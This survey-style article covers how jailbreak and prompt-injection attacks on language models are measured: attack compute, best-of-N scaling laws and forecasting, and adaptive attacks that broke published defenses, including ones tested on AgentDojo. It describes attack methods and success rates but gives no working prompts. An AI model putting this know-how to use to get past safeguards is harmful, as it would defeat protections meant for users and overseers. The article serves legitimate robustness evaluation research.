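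This result doesn't show that token search in general is better than prompts written by a language model. GCG did only moderately better than AutoDAN, and the most successful attack combined a search with a long prompt that people had written and refined. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' study, the attack that used the least compute also relied on handwritten templates. In both studies, the attack that looked most efficient depended on human work that the FLOP count left out.

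Attack success also depends on the setup. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model Llama-2's safety instructions as its system prompt, which made attacks harder. PAIR's success rate was 13% in their tests, compared with 75% to 97% on the safety-trained Tulu and Qwen2.5 models that had at least 3 billion parameters and had received preference optimization. A ranking by FLOPs therefore applies only to the models, judge and system prompt used to produce it.

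Boreiko and colleagues had a further reason for using a simple table. A filter could instead use the target model to score how natural a prompt looks, but the attacker would then have to run the model on every candidate. This would slow attacks and lower their success at a fixed compute budget, so the model would look more robust even though the weakness remained. A defense can raise the FLOPs an attack needs just by increasing the compute needed to test each candidate.

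### When the target thinks for longer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's 2024 models o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They gave the models no extra training against attacks.

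Many of the researchers' tests used arithmetic, where success is easy to check. The model had to solve a problem while ignoring all text between two markers. The attacker could write anything there to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another test, a model looked up facts on a web page that contained injected instructions to print a chosen word. The researchers also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the injected text or the number of attempts. On most of these tasks, attack success fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer.

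Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An attacker model often found a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning didn't reliably lower the success rate. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge: more time can help a judge apply a clear law correctly but can't fix a vague one. This seriously limits reasoning as a defense against jailbreaks, because most real safety policies are closer to the vague law. The researchers also describe an attack that removes the protection by making the model reason less.

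Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. That result assumes the attacker can't see the reasoning. If the attacker can, robustness consistently falls as reasoning gets longer, presumably because the model has more chances to write something harmful.

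*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust. It argues that a model can more easily apply its rules to an attack that resembles its training data. If so, longer reasoning can add to the benefit of training against attacks but is a poor substitute for that training.

Longer reasoning also complicates the FLOP count. The rule 2*NL includes the compute for every token the target generates, so if a target reasons for ten times as long, a template attack on it appears to need almost ten times as much compute, even if the same number of attempts breaks it. On a commercial service, the provider runs that computation, for honest users as well as attackers. Larger target models also raise the FLOP count, and Howe and colleagues tried to adjust for this by dividing attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the model.

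### Using the same number of steps differently

The curve of success against compute depends on how the attack divides its budget. Xiao and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7% by splitting its 500 steps into ten short searches and four continuations, and by using a new rule for choosing suffixes. The rule, part of a method called BOSS, is based on how many training requests each suffix nearly solves and on its loss, with extra weight on the hardest half of the requests. An ordinary average of the loss can favor a suffix that keeps improving on requests where it already works.

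Much of the gain came from this rule. BOSS's success rate was 55.0% when it used the rule only to choose which suffixes to continue, and 65.2% when it used the rule only to choose the final suffix. Xiao and colleagues don't report results for ten short searches with the old rule throughout, so these results don't show the effect of breadth alone. When they varied the number of initial searches with the total fixed at 500 steps, success on other models generally peaked at around ten, because more searches left too few steps to continue the good ones.

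BOSS also reduced the search time from 471 minutes to 195. This is surprising because 500 steps with the same number of candidates should require about the same number of FLOPs in either arrangement. Perhaps the short searches ran in parallel, or the original program spent time on checks between steps.

Another approach gives difficult requests more of the budget. GCG optimizes toward a phrase fixed in advance, which the model may be very unlikely to write. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the phrase from the model's own responses. In each round, the attack samples 30 responses to the current prompt, and GPT-4o scores them for harmfulness, relevance and other qualities. The attack then optimizes the suffix for up to ten steps to make the opening of the best response more likely. If no response is good enough, it samples more, up to 100, and if progress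 stalls, it lengthens the suffix.

The attack succeeded on all 100 test requests for each of 40 open models. The researchers set no limit on the number of rounds, so this shows only that the attack eventually worked on every request. The number of rounds needed varied widely. For 31 of the 40 models, the median request took fewer than ten rounds, but for 30 of them, at least one request took more than 30. MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model, had a median of 2 rounds and a maximum of 926. An evaluator who stopped at 30 rounds would have wrongly concluded that most of these models resisted at least one request.

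Xiu and colleagues also compared their attack with four others on four models, limiting each to 300 optimization steps. Their attack had an average success rate of 98.8%, and the next best, I-GCG, averaged 53.2%. The limit doesn't count the new attack's sampled responses, of which there are at least 30 per round, or any of GPT-4o's scoring. It also counts a GCG step, which scores 512 candidates, the same as a step of the new attack, which takes much less compute. On Llama-3-8B, the whole test took 3.7 hours with the new attack and 16.1 with GCG. The new attack may well use fewer FLOPs, but the comparison doesn't establish this because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's computers. GPT-4o also judged which attacks succeeded, so the new attack was optimized using scores from the same model that determined its success rate.

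On recent commercial models, attacks that rewrite prompts also have most of their successes early. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted successes by step for TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once. The first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, and by the third step there were far fewer new ones. The study concludes that additional compute brings diminishing returns. Some decline is inevitable because the easiest requests break first. The decline shows that more steps of this kind of attack add little, but a different attack could still break the remaining requests. The study's most successful attack on Fable 5.1 used persuasive rewriting with no repeated steps.

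### What FLOPs leave out

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs because a FLOP count doesn't depend on the type of GPU or how well the code uses it, and because an evaluator can convert it into energy, time or money. These are good reasons when the attacker has the model's weights and runs everything on the same hardware. When the model is behind a company's interface, the number of queries is more likely to limit the attacker.

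He, Wen and colleagues (2026) count calls to the target in *Fair ASR*. Outsiders usually can't calculate a closed model's FLOPs because they don't know its size, but anyone can count the calls. Providers also limit and monitor calls, and an attacker who makes too many may lose the account. A GCG search on a surrogate can use a huge number of FLOPs and then send the target a single query, which gives the provider very little to detect. Sampling thousands of variants from a small model and sending them to the target may use less compute but is much easier to notice.

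The ranking of attacks can change with the number of calls, just as it can with FLOPs. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP broke 60.5% of requests within five calls, and an attack that repeatedly samples random variations of the prompt broke 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the random variations broke 96.0% and TAP broke 91.5%. These counts include only calls to the target, and some attacks do much of their computing elsewhere. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests with an attacker model, needed the fewest target calls of the automated attacks but often ran the attacker model many times before sending anything to the target. He and colleagues report calls to the attacker model separately, because some attackers are limited by how many accounts they have and others by computing power.

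An attacker's skill is harder to measure than its compute. Two attacker models of the same size that write the same number of tokens have the same FLOP count, even if one writes much better prompts. The count also excludes a skilled person's time. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models with attacks that imitate human testers. More capable attackers did better, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is a reason to distrust a low success rate from a weak attacker, however much compute it used.

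Ready-made attacks are the extreme case. In He and colleagues' tests, one handwritten template that hides the request inside code succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with one call each. The recorded compute per request is one response, plus the judge's compute if the evaluator counts it. As with a published suffix, this figure is accurate for an attacker who downloads the template, but it excludes the work of inventing the template.

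## How success rises with repeated attempts

An attacker whose attempt fails can try again. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the same prompt may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Small changes to the prompt add more variation. The gain from further attempts depends less on the average success rate than on how much that rate varies between requests.

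### One request and many requests

Suppose an attempt at one request succeeds with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{success@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 1%, this gives about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. For a set of *n* requests with different probabilities, the attack success rate after *k* attempts at each is the average

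$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The ASR after repeated attempts depends on how *p* varies across requests, not just on its average. If every request has a *p* of 1%, the ASR after 100 independent attempts is 63%. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the average *p* is still 1%, but the ASR stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. An evaluator who made one attempt per request would expect to measure 1% in both cases.

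For a given average success rate per attempt, the ASR after repeated attempts is highest when all requests are equally hard, because more attempts at a request that is already broken add nothing. Putting the average into the formula for a single request therefore gives an upper limit, and real results can fall far below it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt in a graphical interface without safeguards and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance, the rate would reach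 90% after a dozen attempts. Some of these scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

When an evaluator has made *m* attempts at a request and *c* of them succeeded, the best estimate of success@*k* is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *m* include a success:

$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

With one success in 100 attempts, the estimate for 50 attempts is exactly 50%. Using 1% as *p* in the first formula would give only 39%, which is too low on average. But the better estimate exists only for *k* up to *m*. Estimates for larger *k* are forecasts, and they depend mostly on the requests with no successes so far. A request with no successes in 100 attempts could have a *p* of zero or, at the 95% confidence limit, as much as 3%.

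### A power law for the average

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) measured how often an attack succeeds through repeated random variation alone. A program randomly scrambles letters, changes capitalization and alters characters in a request, sends the result to the model, and repeats this until an automatic judge flags an answer as harmful. It doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones. The researchers tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked every flagged answer by hand. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000. A single attempt with the unaltered request succeeded only 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

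Across 500 attempts, the random changes raised the success rate to at least 3.5 times that of resending the plain text. But a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. The *p* of a request in this attack is thus an average over many altered versions, some of which work much better than others.

For many models, the results followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

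Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. On logarithmic axes, the plot of −log(ASR) against *N* is a straight line with slope −*b*. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a *b* of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). On that line, 1,000 attempts would succeed on 62% of requests and 100,000 on 88%.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the ASR at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average errors were 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with a high ASR, which made those models look safer than they were. The observed curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 also leveled off for a reason unrelated to the models. The program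 had stopped at answers that the automatic judge wrongly called harmful. After a manual check, those requests counted as unbroken, even though their remaining attempts had not been used.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law is puzzling because (1 − *p*)ᵏ falls exponentially, much faster than any power of *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this exponential decline on each individual request in the Best-of-N data. Only the average over requests followed a power law.

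Their explanation is that the requests differ enormously in difficulty. After *k* attempts, most requests with *p* well above 1/*k* have broken and most with *p* well below it haven't, so the unbroken share is close to the share with *p* below 1/*k*. Suppose 40% of requests have *p* below 1 in 100, 20% below 1 in 1,000 and 10% below 1 in 10,000. The unbroken share then roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with *b* of about 0.3. At every stage, the requests about to break are ones that earlier attempts had hardly any chance of breaking.

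Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, −log(ASR) falls in proportion to *k*⁻ᵇ for large *k* if and only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. The easy requests don't affect the exponent. This also explains why −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law on Llama 3 8B, an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request to that model could be broken within the budget, so there was no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average down.

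The proof shows how a power law can arise, but not why requests to a language model should be distributed this way. It also concerns values of *p* very close to zero, which a small test can't measure.

### Forecasting from a hundred attempts

If the distribution of *p* determines the curve, an evaluator can estimate that distribution and calculate the curve from it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is sounder than fitting a line to the observed success rates. Fitting a line assumes that the rates at different *k* are independent and equally precise, but they come from the same attempts and vary in precision. The data also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of *k* larger than those tested, in which case the line is fitted to an earlier part of the curve, where the slope is different.

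In their tests on jailbreaks, mathematics and programming, line fitting often forecast success rates above 100%, partly because of the line they chose. The fit they print is a straight line for −log of the success rate against log *k*, which allows forecasts above 100%, unlike the formula of Hughes and colleagues. The poor result is therefore weaker evidence against the original method than the statistical objections are.

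Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, develop the same idea for jailbreaks. They assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. A smaller α puts more requests near zero, and a larger β leaves fewer with a high *p*. Averaging (1 − *p*)ᴺ over this distribution gives

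$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\ \beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard integral that most statistical software can compute. For large *N*, the unbroken share is proportional to *N*⁻ᵅ, so the Beta model leads to a power law with α as its exponent. The researchers choose α and β to make the observed number of successes on each request as likely as possible. For the forecast itself, they prefer to start from the ASR measured at the small budget *n*:

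$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-\text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The test used three attacks, two models and two judges, with 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, to forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the success@*k* formula, was off by 12.04 points. It forecasts no success at 1,000 attempts for any request that had none in the first 100.

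The gain over the simple method is convincing, but the small average error calls for some caution because the true rate was above 97% in half of the twelve combinations, where a forecast could be less than 3 points too high at most. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low. The largest error was about 6 points, for random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

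In these experiments, too, the ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM, the trained suffix generator, did better than random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt but fell behind by the 15th. At 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 75% of requests, compared with 93% for the character changes, as scored by the HarmBench judge. One plausible reason is that the generator keeps producing similar suffixes, which succeed very often on some requests and hardly ever on others. Researchers disagree about how to compare single-attempt and best-of-*k* rates fairly.

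### Two forecasts from the same data

The Beta model assumes that no request has a *p* of exactly zero, so every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues also describe a version in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, perhaps because a filter always catches them. The ASR then levels off at 1 − π. A small test may not provide enough data to determine which version is right.

The table below compares the two models in an invented example. In the plain Beta model, α is 0.3 and β is 5.35. In the other model, 25% of requests are unbreakable and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.66 and β = 9.8.

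| Attempts per request | ASR if every request can break | ASR if 25% are unbreakable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 30 | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 1,000 | 79.6% | 71.5% |
| 10,000 | 89.8% | 74.2% |

Up to 100 attempts, the curves are never more than about 1.3 percentage points apart. With 100 test requests, the standard error around the middle of the curve is about 5 points, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts could not tell the curves apart by success rate. The number of successes on each request would be further evidence, but probably too weak to decide between them. At 10,000 attempts, the forecasts differ by almost 16 points, with 10% of requests remaining unbroken in one and 26% in the other.

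About 40 of the 100 requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts. More attempts at these requests would help show which model fits better. If the evaluator makes another 900 attempts at each, the plain Beta model predicts that about 20 will break, and the model with unbreakable requests predicts about 12. This takes up to 36,000 attempts, but none go to requests that have already broken.

Kazdan and colleagues recommend a similar approach from the start. Their program always tries the request with the fewest successes so far and, among those, the one with the fewest attempts. They calculate that the ideal allocation gives the most attempts to requests with a *p* near 1/(2*k*), where *k* is the number of attempts in the forecast. For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, these requests succeed about once in 2,000 tries, so 100 attempts at one of them will usually all fail. In simulations, their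 sampling method did at least as well as an even split, but on the real data they couldn't separate its benefit from that of the Beta fit.

Even an unlimited number of attempts wouldn't make the forecast correct if the Beta distribution is the wrong shape. The estimates of α and β would settle on the best-fitting Beta curve, which can still differ from the true one.

### A model that missed its own data

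This happened in *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers disguised 100 HarmBench requests as code-completion tasks and sent each one 100 times to models defended by SAGE, a prompt that makes the model assess a request before answering. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, 22% against Qwen2.5-7B and 15% against Gemma-2-9B. To forecast the effect of more attempts, they fitted a zero-inflated Beta model, which allows for a share of requests on which the attack never succeeds.

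| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted at 100 attempts | Forecast at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

All three forecasts for 1,000 attempts are lower than the rates already measured at 100. They can't be right, because a request broken within 100 attempts also counts as broken within 1,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the distribution of *p*. Some requests broke on almost every attempt and a long tail broke only rarely, and a single Beta curve can't represent both groups as well as the requests that can't be broken. They drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

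The poor fit may be partly due to the fitting method, which matched the mean and similar averages of the success rates. Easy requests dominate those averages. Feng and colleagues instead maximized the likelihood of the counts. Their preferred version of the forecast would have hidden the problem, because it is built to match the measured ASR at 100 attempts however badly the Beta curve fits. An evaluator who uses that version should also check the fitted curve at smaller numbers of attempts.

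The starting point of a forecast can also be unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma test with a new random seed and on different hardware, the share of broken requests fell from 15% to 8%, although the success rate per attempt barely changed (from 0.22% to 0.20%). With only about 22 successes in 10,000 attempts, whether they fall on 8 requests or 15 is largely luck.

Standard error bars don't fix this. Zhang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. In a simulation where every request had a *p* of 1%, so that the true ASR at 100 attempts was 63.4%, their 95% interval contained the true value only 4% of the time. Resampling can remove a request's only success but can't add one to a request that had none, so the intervals are too low. The error is worst when most of the broken requests broke only once or twice.

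### Does the curve keep its shape?

Two recent studies question whether a power law holds at large budgets. One of them, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), proposes that the difficulty of requests, measured as −log *p*, roughly follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than the Beta model, so the exponent keeps rising with *N* instead of settling at a constant. Biroli tested this on 400 AdvBench requests with up to 10,000 attempts each, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of leveling off. The exponent should also rise somewhat under the Beta model, but only up to α.

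When Biroli's model was fitted to 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen2.5 models. The Beta model's predictions were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the smaller Qwen, both sets of predictions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, when the unbroken share fell below one in a thousand. That is less than half a request out of 400, so the advantage beyond this point has little practical meaning. The difference on the larger Qwen appeared earlier and is better evidence for Biroli's model.

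The judge in the main experiment was also very lenient. In a blind check on the smaller Qwen, people agreed with only 14% of its "harmful" verdicts. Biroli's model still forecast well with a stricter judge, whose verdicts people agreed with 79% of the time.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure. Without an adversarial suffix, the unbroken share fell as a power law. With a suffix from GCG or a prompt from AutoDAN, it fell faster on weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B, following

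$$1 - \text{ASR}(k) \approx C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

The exponential factor appears if every request has a *p* at or above some minimum. The researchers interpret this to mean that a strong attack gives even the best-protected requests a real chance of breaking, so repeated attempts soon break them. On a stronger OpenAI model, the power law still held under the attack.

Biroli argues that an exponential decline can also come from having too few test requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have broken, the rest of the curve describes that request alone and so declines exponentially. Among random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential part began later in larger ones. If Halder and colleagues are right about a true minimum, the exponential part should begin at about the same point however many requests the evaluator adds. Biroli's test used random noise, while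 Halder and colleagues saw the effect under optimized attacks, so nobody has yet run the test on the attacks the two explanations disagree about.

### When attempts learn from each other

All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent, so they don't cover attacks that revise a prompt after each failure. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) recorded how success rose for one such attack. A language model writes a fake conversation that leads up to the harmful request. A judge then scores the target's answer from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means instructions that a novice could follow. High-scoring conversations serve as examples for the next attempt. The researchers allowed 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests.

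| Model | Score 4 or 5, after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts | Score 5, after 10 / 50 / 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 100% / 100% | 62% / 88% / 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% / 100% / 100% | 36% / 68% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% / 96% / 100% | 48% / 78% / 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% / 74% / 90% | 28% / 46% / 72% |

At the lower threshold, the ASR reached its maximum by the 10th attempt on Qwen3-8B, the 50th on Llama-3.1-70B, and the 100th on the smaller gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. On the larger gpt-oss, it was still rising when the test ended. At the stricter threshold, the ASR was still rising between 50 and 100 attempts on all four models, so whether a curve has flattened depends on what counts as a success.

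In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' results, the ASR for gpt-oss-120B at the stricter threshold rose by 18 points between 10 and 50 attempts and by 26 points between 50 and 100. These figures don't support their conclusion that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit.

If the attempts were independent, the chance that the next one breaks a remaining request could, on average, only stay the same or fall, because the easiest requests break first. Here it rose from about 0.7% per attempt to about 1.3%. With 50 requests, some of the increase may be chance, but an increase is expected if the attack was learning from its earlier attempts. A Beta model fitted to the first 50 attempts couldn't represent such an increase and would probably have forecast too low a success rate after 100 attempts.

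## What happened to robustness claims when attacks were strengthened

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to retest defenses that their developers had reported to be robust, and most of those defenses failed. But the retests usually changed several things at once, such as the search method, the budget and the attacker's goal, so it is often hard to tell why a defense failed.

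### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

The first large retests involved image classifiers. The attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. The usual attack follows the gradient, much as GCG does.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, often without their developers intending it. Some included a step that has no gradient. Others added randomness, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next, or ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers approximated the missing gradients and averaged the random ones, which broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

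One of the six defenses randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. The researchers couldn't reduce accuracy below what the developers had claimed, but those claims were modest. In the retest, the models labeled 47% and 15% of attacked images correctly.

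By 2020, developers tested nearly all their new defenses with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and bypassed all of them, usually with a simpler attack than the developers had used. They found that seven of the developers' attacks optimized a poorly chosen objective, and five used an unsuitable optimizer or too few steps or restarts.

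One defense used a separate detector for each class of image. The developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, although only the detector for the predicted class could reject the image. Correcting the attack's objective cut accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point, so the original attack had failed mainly because of its objective.

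It is less clear why accuracy fell for k-Winners Take All, a defense that makes the loss jump around with every tiny change to the image. Its developers had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400, and the loss still didn't fall reliably. They then estimated each step's direction from 20,000 random changes to the image, and accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. This is a better optimizer, but 100 such steps also take two million gradient computations per image, about 50,000 times as many as the original test.

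### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their developers had typically tested them on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a generic search such as GCG on a small compute budget.

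The twelve defenses work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt, for example by marking which parts to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

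For each defense, the researchers chose whichever of four types of attack seemed most promising. They used the first, GCG, only on RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model writes a text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and revises the text. Each test case gets 32 separate sessions of five rounds, or 160 texts in all, and training adjusts the attacker model's weights to favor texts that scored well. The search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts and has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the promising ones, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth attack was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

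Reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and every case tried against StruQ. It also bypassed Data Sentinel in every case and raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. The StruQ paper had already reported a 58% success rate for GCG on Llama, so it never claimed a near-zero rate for optimized attacks.

For the other defenses, Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads data containing an injected instruction while handling tasks such as email and travel bookings. The table compares the benchmark's standard fixed attack with the search. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes.

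| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to success | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
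| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate on GPT-5 Mini with every defense and with no defense. An evaluator who tested a defense only with the fixed attack on that model would have measured perfect robustness and credited the defense for it.

On Gemini, the median length of a successful search ranged from 13 to 46 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The developers of these defenses could easily have run such a test, so a shortage of compute is a poor explanation for their near-zero attack success rates.

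Two defenses did better than the headline suggests. PIGuard held the search's success rate to 71% on Gemini, but it almost halved the agent's utility. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to attribute to chance with 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that changes to the prompt add no robustness. They expect that several parallel searches per case would also reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

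Judging errors are unlikely to explain the high rates, because the researchers checked the attacks by hand. These checks were warranted because, in an early attempt against StruQ, an attacker that could choose the phrase the model had to print learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised the attacker's score without showing any weakness in the defense.

### What people found that the search missed

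The competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model and a task. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded. The search, using up to 800 queries, succeeded in only 20 (69%).

That comparison pools the results of everyone who tried. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Hundreds of people trying independently are more like hundreds of searches from different starting points, but the automated attack ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that restarts might have helped it considerably, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

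Only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, depending on how long the model reasoned. But participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran and could keep trying, and as a group they still broke the defense.

A year later, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human testers had almost stopped finding attacks that worked. They note that attacks from another public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But those are old attacks replayed on new models, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people could do with new attacks.

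Their own attack uses a swarm of AI agents, split into teams that work on the same injection at once, post notes to a shared board and look at each other's best candidates. Each team starts with a strategy, which the program can take from a database of strategies that worked before. This is a warm start that provides advice rather than text. The most robust model resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget. All the models resisted less when a more capable model ran the attack.

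The goal in these tests was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring booking. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing that the action was dangerous. This makes the test a better measure of whether a model ignores injected instructions, but the results don't directly contradict low success rates on harmful goals. The researchers also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini.

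### Agents that design the search

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because every defense needs its own analysis. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate a different part of the work, the design of the search algorithm. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods, many of them descendants of GCG. It wrote a new algorithm, ran it within a fixed FLOP budget and read the results, repeating this cycle about 100 times.

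In the main experiment, the algorithm had to find a 15-token suffix that, with no other input, made a model print ten randomly chosen tokens. A random target has no meaning and no standard first word such as "Sure", so tricks specific to jailbreaks don't help, and an algorithm that gets a lower loss must be better at searching. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B, then Gemma-7B, moving to the next model when progress stalled.

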